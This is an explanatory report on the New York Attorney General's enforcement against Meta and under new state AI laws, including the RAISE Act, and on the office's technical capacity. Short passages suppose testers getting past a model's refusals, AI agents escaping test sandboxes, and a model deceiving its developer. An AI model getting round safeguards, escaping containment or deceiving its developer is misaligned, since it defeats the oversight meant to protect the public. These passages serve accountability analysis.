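New York has taken part in two large multistate lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It led the first, an antitrust suit, and lost mainly because the states had waited too long to sue. The second, over harm to young users, ended in August 2026 with a settlement that guarantees New York about $789 million over ten years. Both suits are a better guide to a long legal fight with a rich AI developer than the data breach cases are.

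### The antitrust suit

On 9 December 2020, 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam filed an antitrust suit against Facebook, which changed its name to Meta the following year. They alleged that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove potential competitors, and that it had cut off outside apps that might become rivals. They asked the court to make it sell both businesses. The FTC sued over much the same conduct on the same day.

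Judge James Boasberg dismissed the states' suit in 2021. Barbara Underwood, New York's solicitor general, argued the appeal. Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal in *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023).

The claims about Instagram and WhatsApp failed because of laches, a rule that lets a court reject a claim if the plaintiff waited unreasonably long to sue and the delay harmed the defendant. Laches has no fixed number of years. English judges developed it in the 18th century for requests such as injunctions, which had no statutory deadline.

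The states had sued under section 16 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 law that lets any "person, firm, corporation, or association" seek an injunction against an antitrust violation. They accepted that laches applies to an ordinary person who sues under that section, but argued that they were exempt as sovereign governments. The judges found this argument close to self-defeating, because section 16 does not mention sovereigns. A state can use it only by counting as a "person", which makes the state subject to laches.

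The court used the four-year deadline for antitrust damages suits as a guide to whether the delay was unreasonable. The states had sued about eight years after the Instagram purchase and six years after the WhatsApp purchase. They had reason to know about the deals, because both were public and the FTC had openly investigated the first. The delay also harmed Facebook, which had spent years combining the businesses and had abandoned its own photo app after buying Instagram. Separating the companies would cost much more than it would have in 2012.

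The federal government does not depend on section 16, because the original Sherman Act already let it seek antitrust injunctions. In 1990 the Supreme Court suggested that laches might bar a late private suit against a completed merger even when the government could still challenge it. The D.C. Circuit treated the states like private plaintiffs, though it admitted it might be reading too much into the Supreme Court's words. According to *Old, Not Odd*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the D.C. Circuit's ruling "laid bare the limitations of state antitrust enforcement".

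The states also lost their claims about Facebook's rules for outside apps, this time on the merits. They had quoted only part of the 2011 and 2013 rules, and the judges found that the full text restricted developers less than the states had alleged. Facebook had also dropped the rules by 2018, so an injunction would have achieved nothing.

The federal government could sue late, and the FTC's case went further. Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint too, but allowed an amended version to proceed on the acquisitions. After a trial in 2025, he ruled for Meta that November because the FTC had not proved that the company still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

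### Public assurances and internal research

The second case began with a leak in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave *The Wall Street Journal* a large collection of internal documents. Meta's researchers had written on one 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues.

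The newspaper's reports prompted a group of states to investigate Meta. On 24 October 2023, James and 32 other attorneys general filed a federal lawsuit, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *AG James Joins Federal Lawsuit Against Meta*. They accused Meta of designing its apps to be addictive, collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and misleading the public in breach of state consumer protection laws such as New York's General Business Law 349.

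The deception claim resembled the one against Exxon because the states compared what Meta published with what it used internally. The states alleged that Meta issued nationwide reports claiming its platforms were mostly safe, but knew that young users came across harmful content far more often than it disclosed, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023).

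Much of the gap came from the choice of measure. Meta's reports gave the share of all views that went to content breaking its rules, while an internal survey asked users what they had encountered in the past week. A very small share of views can still mean that many teenagers see something harmful, so both numbers could be accurate even though the published one was too reassuring to parents.

### Section 230

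Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The states tried to avoid this protection by suing over Meta's own design choices and statements, a law scholar explains in DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*.

In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing the case against Meta in California, held that Section 230 blocked much of the claim that features such as infinite scroll were unfair to young users. She let the deception claims continue because Meta itself had made the statements at issue.

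Section 230 would probably be little help to a developer in a RAISE Act case. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a chatbot generates, but the Act's duties concern the developer's own documents, reports and conduct.

### The trial and the settlement

The trial began in Oakland in August 2026. According to *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children*, the jury was to hear consumer protection claims from only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and children's privacy claims from all 29 states still in the case. No jury has therefore considered New York's own deception claim.

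The states used internal evidence to challenge Meta's public statements. They accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting a safety feature called Take a Break when very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Meta denied misleading anyone, arguing that it could not have deceived consumers about addiction because psychiatry does not recognise "social media addiction" as a condition.

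The two sides settled on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify. They had been negotiating for more than two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. It covers 51 attorneys general, including some who had not joined the federal suit. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus about $5 billion if other major platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Reports of the maximum vary slightly. New York is guaranteed $78.9 million a year and could receive up to $34 million more a year if the other platforms adopt such protections, according to FOX 5 NY's *Meta’s landmark $18 billion settlement*. The state will also receive $29.9 million from a settlement over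 Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data.

| | Antitrust suit | Youth-harm suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 9 December 2020 | 24 October 2023 |
| Ended | 27 April 2023, on appeal | 26 August 2026, by settlement |
| Time from filing to end | Nearly 2½ years | 2 years and 10 months |
| Time since the events that prompted it | 8 years to sue over Instagram, 6 over WhatsApp | About 2 years from the leak to the lawsuit, 5 to the settlement |
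| Money for New York | None | About $789 million guaranteed, up to $1.13 billion |
| Changes at the company | None | Limits on teenagers' use, an independent auditor, a ban on misleading safety claims |

Under the settlement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps and cannot use them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent changes the setting. They can also turn off autoplay, although Section 230 had weakened the states' claim about such features. An independent auditor will check whether Meta has introduced the protections and if they work. Meta must not make false or misleading claims about its safety tools, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

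Those terms may matter more than the money. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026), so each year's guaranteed payments come to about 0.6% of that. Meta's shares rose 4.4% in early trading after the news. It is too soon to know whether the limits will improve teenagers' health or how many teenagers will get around them.

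### What internal documents could prove about an AI developer

The Meta case suggests that the Attorney General would look inside an AI company for evidence that its public safety claims are misleading. For example, a developer might report that its model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, even though its own testers can get past the refusals within an hour whenever they try. The figure could be true and still mislead, because the people most likely to misuse the model will keep trying. The testers' notes would be the best evidence that the figure was misleading.

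Companies can make such records harder to get by claiming attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege at the settlement hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. An AI developer might ask its lawyers to commission risky tests and then claim privilege over the results. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, but a dispute over it can take months.

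A developer could also run fewer tests. Haugen could leak Meta's research only because Meta had done it, and other companies may conclude that studying their own products creates legal risk. Large developers are required to follow their own frameworks, but this only partly counters that incentive.

### The cost of acting late

Laches should rarely be an obstacle for the Attorney General under the RAISE Act. The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a federal antitrust law, and New York's courts have generally refused to apply laches against the state when it enforces a public right. Suits for the Act's penalties will face a statutory deadline instead.

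The practical problem would remain. By the time the office asked a judge to restrict a model under Executive Law 63(12), hospitals and software companies might have built products on it, and the judge would have to weigh the disruption to them. If the developer had published the model's weights, the judge could not recall the copies. If DIGIT had received a warning a year earlier, the office might also have to explain why it had waited.

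### Suing with other states

New York shared the work on the youth-harm case with a coalition of states. The joint motion lists 12 lawyers for California and two for New York. This is only a rough measure of effort, but it suggests that New York did not do the most work. FOX 5 NY describes New York as a co-leader of the litigation, while the Los Angeles Times does not include it among the eight states that led the investigation.

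Joining a coalition also means sharing control and waiting while other states' claims go first. New Mexico sued Meta separately and won $942 million in 2026 through a jury verdict and a later ruling by a judge. That is more than New York's guaranteed share, even though New Mexico has about a tenth of New York's population. But Meta is challenging those judgments, so New Mexico could still end up with less or nothing.

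Other attorneys general cannot sue under the RAISE Act. They could join New York in a case about false safety claims, because every state has a consumer protection law, and California could add claims under its own frontier AI law. New York would probably be alone in a case about a missed 72-hour deadline that other states do not impose.

The office would also have less leverage under the RAISE Act. Before the trial, Meta said that the four states with consumer claims were seeking up to $1.4 trillion in penalties, while the states suggested a figure closer to $200 billion. Either amount would give a company a strong reason to accept an auditor. A developer facing a maximum RAISE Act penalty of $7 million, as in the example of the three skipped tests, could spend more than that on lawyers without much concern. The office would therefore have good reason to add claims under section 349.

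### Reports before harm

The Meta cases and the RAISE Act differ most in timing. Meta did not have to send its research to any state, so the attorneys general learned of it from a newspaper after the harm they alleged had begun. The RAISE Act's quarterly summaries should reach New York before anyone is hurt. The Act also defines catastrophic risk, so a developer has less room to argue over the term's meaning, as Meta did with addiction.

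Early information helps only if someone acts on it. The FTC investigated the Instagram purchase in 2012, when stopping it would have been far easier, and closed the inquiry without taking action. Eight years later it sued to undo the deal. DIGIT could similarly fail to act on a worrying summary, and the Attorney General might then learn about the risk from a leak, as the states did with Instagram.

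## Which AI laws does the Attorney General already enforce?

The states had to rely on general consumer protection laws and a 1998 children's privacy law in their case against Meta. New York now also has laws on particular uses of AI, which the Attorney General can enforce. Three took effect between November 2025 and June 2026. A fourth, on chatbots and minors, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act.

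### AI companions

Article 47 of the General Business Law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, covers AI companions. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* describes these as systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". A clear example is a romantic-partner app that remembers what its user said last week.

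*§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) also requires the operator to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline.

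Under New York's AI companion law, the Attorney General can seek an injunction and fines of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. The fines go to suicide prevention programmes. When the law took effect, Governor Hochul sent AI companies an open letter about it, and Attorney General James warned that she would hold them accountable for unsafe products, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

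The office could check for the notice by keeping a conversation open for three hours. It could also pose as a user in distress and see how the app responds, though the office and the company might disagree about how many warning signs the app can miss if the company is making reasonable efforts.

The definition may be a bigger obstacle. A general-purpose chatbot can act as a friend if a user asks it to, but its developer could argue that it did not design the chatbot to simulate a relationship.

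### Prices set with personal data

The Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display a notice in capital letters saying so. The law exempts insurers, financial institutions and some subscription contracts.

A court can impose up to $1,000 per violation and issue an injunction without proof of harm, according to FindLaw's *General Business Law*. But the Attorney General must first send a cease-and-desist letter giving the business a set time to fix the problem, according to Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*. A business that adds the notice in time probably owes no penalty under the Act, however long it went without one. The Act preserves liability under other laws, so the office could still sue under section 349 if it can show that the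 missing notice deceived customers.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law on 2 July 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) called the notice a "misleading and ominous warning", because retailers use such pricing to help customers save money. The group argued that the First Amendment prevented the state from forcing stores to display the notice.

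Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the National Retail Federation's suit against New York's surveillance pricing law on 8 October, according to Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). He held that the notice the law requires reasonably served the state's interest in helping consumers understand how businesses set prices (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*). The state could not enforce the law while the case was before him, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*.

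The retailers appealed, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025). The New York Attorney General filed the *Brief for Appellee* (2026) on 10 February, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed its own brief supporting the law. As of early December 2026, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled. Rakoff decided the case before either side had presented evidence about what shoppers think the notice means, so the appeals court will probably decide it on legal questions rather than on how the notice works in practice.

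### The Instacart inquiry

James issued a consumer alert in November 2025 asking New Yorkers to report businesses that failed to display the notice. Her inquiry into the grocery delivery company Instacart followed a study in four US cities by Consumer Reports and other non-profits. Instacart had shown shoppers different prices for the same groceries at the same store, and the total for an identical list varied by 7% on average, according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (2026). Instacart said in December that it had stopped its price experiments, but it would still allow tests of discounts and promotions, according to Consumer Reports (2025).

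On 8 January 2026, 59 days after the law took effect, James demanded records from Instacart. She said the company's pricing disclosures were "buried on a page" that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print. Instacart had until 29 January to produce records of its pricing tests and the screens that customers saw, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document “Price Experiments”* (2026).

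James also asked Instacart for its pricing agreements with retailers and brands, and to explain how it chose customers for its experiments, according to Godoy (2026). Instacart said it believed it was in full compliance.

Whether Instacart broke the law could depend on how it chose which customers got which prices, because the Act covers only prices set with personal data. If it assigned prices at random, it could argue that it owed nobody a notice, even though two people paid different amounts for the same eggs. If it used customers' shopping history, the dispute would be about whether the notice was clear enough. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

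### Synthetic performers in advertisements

Since 9 June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement has had to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that appears to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real person, such as an AI-generated shopper praising a detergent. The law exempts audio advertisements, and advertisements for films and games if they use the performer in the same way as the film or game does.

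The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law is harder to enforce than section 349 because the office must show that the producer knew. For that, it would need evidence such as an invoice from an AI video service or an email from the advertising agency.

### Chatbots and minors

Hochul signed article 48 of the General Business Law on 28 October 2026. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with James's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

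Published accounts disagree about when New York's chatbot safety law for minors takes effect. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, while Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* says it will take effect in six months. Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June 2027.

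Under the final bill, published by the New York State Senate, the act "shall take effect January 1, 2027". The six-month figure may come from the Senate's first version of the bill, which would have started 180 days after signing, in late April. Hochul may have agreed with legislators on a delay until June, but legislators would have to pass a chapter amendment to change the date.

Article 48 covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including general-purpose chatbots. It exempts a business's internal tools. It also exempts tools for customer service, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. An algebra tutor that can discuss only algebra might be exempt, but a general chatbot that helps with homework would not be.

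The law bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors. Some are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, secrecy or sexual conversations. Others are common in chatbots, including flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion of a personal or professional relationship. A chatbot also may not use personal or health information that a minor shared in an earlier session, so a tutoring chatbot could not use the fact that a student mentioned having dyslexia last week.

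A company may offer these features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor, so it cannot avoid the ban by not asking. Until the Attorney General's rules are in place, a company can accept a user's stated age only if the user claims to be under 18. It must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

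The Attorney General can seek an injunction, restitution, damages and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order disgorgement, including the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". Losing a model could cost an AI company far more than the penalties.

These remedies may weaken the office's argument that Executive Law 63(12) allows an injunction for RAISE Act violations. A developer could argue that the same Legislature authorized injunctions in article 48 a few months after removing them from the RAISE Act, so it knew how to provide them.

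The first version would also have let injured people sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The final law leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, so families must rely on the office or sue under other laws.

### Will the chatbot law survive a challenge?

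Business groups called article 48 unconstitutionally vague and overly broad as soon as Hochul signed it (Atkins, 2026, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*). Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

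The concern is reasonable. If a chatbot tells a 16-year-old that her essay is excellent, that could be flattery or accurate feedback. If it recommends the blue dress over the green one, that could be a personal opinion or an answer to her question. The Attorney General can reduce this uncertainty by writing rules under article 48. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT has the power to write rules.

The article is clearer about deception. It prohibits features that have the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors about whether the chatbot is human, the same test that courts use under 63(12). The test also protects "credulous and unthinking" minors, so a company could not defend itself by arguing that a sensible teenager would have known the chatbot was not human.

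A recent ruling on rent-setting software makes a First Amendment challenge more plausible. New York prohibited landlords from using recommendations from certain software to set rents, and the software company RealPage sued. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked that provision while the case continues, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). She called the decision a "close call", but held that the recommendations were commercial speech even though software generated them, and that the state probably had not shown a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal.

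The pricing law only makes a business add a factual notice, while the rent provision restricted what landlords could do with the software's advice. Article 48 goes further than either because it restricts what software can write. The state would have a stronger reason for this because the law protects children and lets adults keep the features by passing an age check. A challenger would probably focus on adults who refuse the check and on vague terms such as flattery. If a court struck down only those terms, the severability clause would keep the rest in force, including the ban on encouraging suicide.

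### Penalties by the day and by the violation

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Notice before suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Disclosure and a suicide-risk protocol | $15,000 a day | Apparently none |
| Algorithmic pricing | 10 November 2025 | Disclosure | $1,000 per violation | Letter and time to fix the problem |
| Synthetic performers | 9 June 2026 | Disclosure | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation | Apparently none |
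| Chatbots and minors | 1 January 2027 | Banned features and age checks | $25,000 per violation | None |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, incident reports and following the developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None specified |

If a companion app used by 1,000 minors in New York broke both the companion law and the chatbot law for 30 days, the maximum penalty under the companion law would be $450,000, regardless of how many people used the app. Under the chatbot law, a court could impose up to $25 million if it counted each minor as one violation. That is more than the $16 million maximum in the earlier RAISE Act example of skipped tests and false reports.

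The RAISE Act's penalties are much larger per violation, but violations are likely to be few. A developer that runs a popular chatbot may therefore face larger total penalties under the chatbot law, even though the RAISE Act deals with far greater dangers.

### Letters before lawsuits

Coverage of the laws now in force mentions no lawsuit or penalty by the office under any of them. The office may have reached a small settlement that went unnoticed, but it has not made a public example of any company. The pricing law is the only one of the four that appears to have faced a constitutional challenge in court.

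The office has so far relied on warnings, requests for complaints and the demand to Instacart, partly because the pricing law requires it to send a letter before seeking a penalty. The AI companion law does not appear to require a letter, but 13 months after it took effect the office had announced no case under it, possibly because companies have complied or because investigations take longer than that.

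The Instacart demand shows that the office can move within two months when outsiders have done the early work. Consumer Reports could compare prices without Instacart's cooperation, and researchers could test a companion app the same way. The office, including its new ASSET Unit, will have fewer outside leads on how developers use their own models internally. The RAISE Act does not give companies time to fix a violation, so a developer that received a letter about a missing report could already owe a penalty.

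## Does the office have the people and skills to judge frontier AI?

A RAISE Act case could depend on whether a company's test of its own model measured what the company claimed, which is harder for a lawyer to judge than whether a website carries a required notice. To win such a case, the Attorney General's office would need people who understand these tests, or reliable access to outside experts who do.

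### From spam to social media

The Bureau of Internet and Technology used to be called the Internet Bureau. In 2013 its work included child safety, privacy, consumer fraud, spyware, spam and free speech, according to *Internet Bureau*, by the New York Attorney General's Office. It also took complaints from the public and mediated disputes between consumers and online sellers.

By 2018 the bureau had its present name and needed a new chief. The office advertised for "an experienced litigator" who could supervise investigations and also try cases personally (*NY Attorney General's Office Bureau of Internet and Technology-Bureau Chief Position*, 2018). Barbara Underwood, then the Attorney General, appointed Kim Berger that June (*A.G. Underwood Announces Appointment Of Kim Berger*, 2018).

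The bureau's priorities change with the technology. The recruitment notice *Assistant Attorney General* (New York Attorney General's Office, November 2024) listed spyware and spam first among the bureau's recent subjects. Eight months later, the Attorney General put harm to young people from social media first.

### Mostly lawyers

In July 2025, the New York Attorney General's Office advertised for lawyers with experience in information technology and consumer protection law. It required a law degree and offered between $87,594 and $182,463 a year, including $4,000 for working in New York City. Leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times the top of that range.

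The bureau also employs detectives, mediators and support staff, whose work includes handling consumer complaints, according to a student job advertisement, *Paid, Part-Time Placement for Graduate & Undergraduate Students*. Elsewhere in the office, a research and analytics department provides data analysis, and the Practice Technologies Group helps lawyers collect and review electronic documents. Even in that group, the office sought an attorney to manage document review, according to *E-Discovery Document Review Manager* (2019). Job advertisements indicate the skills the office wants, but not the bureau's size or workload.

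These skills suit data breach cases well. In the EyeMed case, investigators could establish the main failures from the company's records, and the missing security measures were ordinary.

James also held a symposium on generative AI with academics, advocates and industry representatives in April 2024 and published a report on it that August, according to her office's *Attorney General James Works to Protect New Yorkers*. The office directly supported the drafting of the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq, so its lawyers should know the Act well. But neither the symposium nor the drafting would have taught them to evaluate a model.

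### The ASSET Unit

The ASSET Unit will be in the Economic Justice Division, alongside the bureau. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously the division's special counsel. Besides enforcing the RAISE Act and other AI laws, the unit will develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office, according to StateScoop.

*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the office was still building the team when James announced it. Legal 500 reports that the office was looking for attorneys in late November but mentions no openings for engineers or scientists. Hiring lawyers first makes sense for a unit that has to bring cases, but it will need people with other skills if it is to be the office's source of technical expertise. Legal 500 also believes that ASSET is the first state enforcement team to focus solely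 on AI, so Phillips has no obvious model to copy.

ASSET's work will overlap with the bureau's. If thieves stole users' conversations from a chatbot company, the bureau would have the experience to handle the case, but ASSET would be responsible for AI. Working closely together should solve most of these problems, and the new unit would benefit from colleagues who have already litigated against large technology companies.

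A bigger worry is that ASSET also handles privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. James's office has warned about AI-generated celebrities promoting fake investments. New Yorkers will probably complain about those scams every week, but very few will report that a developer's test for biological weapons risks was unsound. The unit could easily spend most of its time on other work unless Phillips reserves people for frontier developers.

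### DIGIT's staff and money

DIGIT, which will receive developers' reports, is also new. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. He is the deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act. According to Spangler, Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and has taught compliance at Fordham Law School.

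DFS employees with expertise in cybersecurity, technology regulation and AI were already working on the Act when he started, and the state promised more full-time staff in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA. The state's information technology office and its homeland security division are also helping. DIGIT may therefore be better at judging a developer's network security than at judging whether its model can deceive people.

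DIGIT has an advantage over ASSET because large developers fund it through assessments. If it hired 15 specialists at a total cost of $300,000 each per year, it would spend $4.5 million. Split equally among six developers, that would be $750,000 each, or 0.15% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. DIGIT should have enough money to hire experts, though state pay scales might still prevent it from doing so.

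ASSET presumably depends on the Attorney General's ordinary budget, because the assessments pay for administering the Act, not for suing under it. The state has therefore given more secure funding to the office with weaker enforcement powers.

### The research centre at Binghamton

Most of the scientists work outside the Attorney General's office. Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists, who will remain at their own universities, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Its interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, who spoke at the opening of James's 2024 symposium, and Jeannette Wing, who runs research at Columbia University.

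The centre will test advanced models for safety and security. Its researchers will study how models work internally, how autonomous systems behave and how to prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Morrisett told CBS News that such formal methods might help stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The centre will also train AI safety experts, whom the state may eventually be able to hire (Spangler 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*).

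New York's independent AI research centre has $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the State University of New York, according to the governor's office's January announcement, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The centre can also use Empire AI's computers. The governor's office promised an immediate national search for leaders and faculty. Ten months later, the centre had interim leaders and the state was still planning its national recruiting effort.

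The centre may not be ready to help with the first frameworks in January. Its formal role is to work with DIGIT when the state asks, and the Attorney General would need a separate arrangement. Professors with students and research may not have time to read 5,000 pages of test records before a court deadline.

### What lawyers can decide from documents

A RAISE Act case would involve several kinds of judgement, and lawyers could handle more of them than the subject suggests.

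| Question in the case | Evidence | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish the report on time? | Dated web pages and the release announcement | A lawyer |
| Did it run the test it promised? | The framework, test logs and invoices from outside testers | A lawyer |
| When did it learn of an incident? | Internal messages and testimony | A lawyer |
| Was a substitute test as good as the promised one? | Both test designs and their results | A specialist |
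| Did the model's score cross the developer's threshold? | Test settings and the record of each attempt | Usually a specialist |
| Did the model deceive its developer, and did that raise catastrophic risk? | Activity logs and, ideally, access to the model | A specialist, probably several |

Even the first three could become technical. A developer might say it ran the promised test under another name, as part of a larger one. The lawyers would then need someone to tell them whether that was true.

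The harder questions are difficult partly because a lawyer may not know what to ask for. Suppose a framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that "can complete" a certain task in planning a biological attack. The developer finds that its model succeeds in 20% of attempts, decides that this does not count as "can complete", and releases the model without the safeguards.

A user who wants to cause harm can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each has an 80% chance of failing, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. Judged over ten attempts, the model can clearly complete the task.

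The developer's expert would have two good answers. First, the attempts may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a step may make the same mistake every time. Second, a user without training might not recognise the one correct answer among ten. To test the first claim, the state's expert would have to check whether the failures varied, so the state's lawyers would need to have requested the record of each attempt as well as the final score. Testing the second might require an experiment with people.

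An expert who does not fully understand the defendant's methods can damage the office's case, as Peter Boukouzis did in the Exxon trial. Exxon's spreadsheets were at least a familiar kind of evidence, but a frontier developer may have written its own testing software, which perhaps only its staff will have used.

### Where the office could borrow expertise

The office can hire outside experts, as it did against Exxon. However, few people have tested frontier models at length, and many of them work for developers or have been paid by them. The 80 scientists at the Binghamton centre are an obvious alternative. But if the centre had helped DIGIT review a framework and found it adequate, the developer would want to use that review in its defence, so the office may be better off with experts who had no part in the review.

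An expert would also need access to the model itself. The Act requires developers to keep documents for five years, but not to keep old models in working order. A subpoena for documents may not let the expert run the model either. The office should therefore ask the company early on to preserve the model and its testing software.

The office can also learn from the developer's own scientists, whom it can question under oath during an investigation. The person who designed a test usually knows its weaknesses better than any outsider. But a witness can answer a badly chosen question accurately without revealing those weaknesses, so the state still needs someone who knows what to ask.

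DIGIT's reviews could help most before a case starts. Its staff will see filings from every large developer and could notice that one company tests its models far less thoroughly than the others. The Attorney General will benefit only if DIGIT hires people who can spot the difference and then chooses to pass the filings on.

Other states could share the work. A bipartisan group of attorneys general has set up an AI task force to identify emerging problems, develop basic safeguards for developers and coordinate responses, according to the Utah Attorney General. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, claiming that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News. The lawyers will learn a lot about how an AI company works, but they may learn little about testing for catastrophic risk because the case is about consumer protection.

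It is also unclear whether the other states have expertise to spare. StateScoop reports a survey in which 75% of state technology officials called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey covered how states manage their own use of AI, but an attorney general would recruit the same kinds of people. Thirteen states will also get new attorneys general in January 2027, according to Legal 500, and some may have other priorities.

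The independent audits that Illinois will require from January may be more useful than a partner. A developer that operates in both states will probably use much the same framework in each, so New York could subpoena its copy of an audit and start with a specialist's account of where the company fell short. California may follow, since Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up a system for independently auditing AI models.

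Even with these substitutes, the office would need a few technical people on staff. Two specialists paid at the top of the bureau's 2025 salary range for lawyers would cost about $365,000 a year before benefits. They could read a framework when it appeared, tell the lawyers which test records to request and recognise when a developer's explanation made no sense, but they could not replace a trial expert.

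## Can the public obtain a developer's unredacted safety documents?

The public probably cannot obtain a developer's unredacted safety documents unless the state obtains them first. The Attorney General can subpoena a developer's records, but researchers, reporters and other New Yorkers have to rely on what the developer publishes and on the Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), article 6 of the state's Public Officers Law. FOIL covers records that government agencies hold or that someone else keeps for them. The RAISE Act does not require developers to send the state their unredacted frameworks, and it exempts from FOIL most of what they do send.

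### What FOIL opens and what it exempts

Under FOIL, every record of a state or local agency is presumed open unless it falls under a listed exemption, and the agency has to justify a refusal. Anyone, including a developer's competitor, can make a request without giving a reason. The Court of Appeals interprets the exemptions narrowly, and an agency usually has to remove the protected passages and release the rest.

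Five exemptions could matter for AI safety documents:

- records that another state or federal statute specifically exempts;
- trade secrets, and business information whose release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company it came from;
- law enforcement records whose release would interfere with an investigation or a court case;
- records whose release "could endanger the life or safety of any person";
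- records whose release would jeopardise the security of information technology belonging to an agency, or to an organisation that has shared information with one.

The safety exemption is one of the easier ones to meet because the agency only has to show that release "could" endanger someone. The technology exemption would fit information that a developer had given DIGIT about how it guards its model weights.

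### How a company proves competitive injury

The Court of Appeals set out the main test in *Encore College Bookstores* (1995). Barnes & Noble ran the campus bookstore at a state college in Farmingdale, and a rival shop asked the college for Barnes & Noble's list of the textbooks professors had chosen. The court considered how valuable the list was to a competitor and what it would cost to get the same information another way. It let the college withhold the list because releasing it would have spared the rival the work of compiling its own, at Barnes & Noble's expense.

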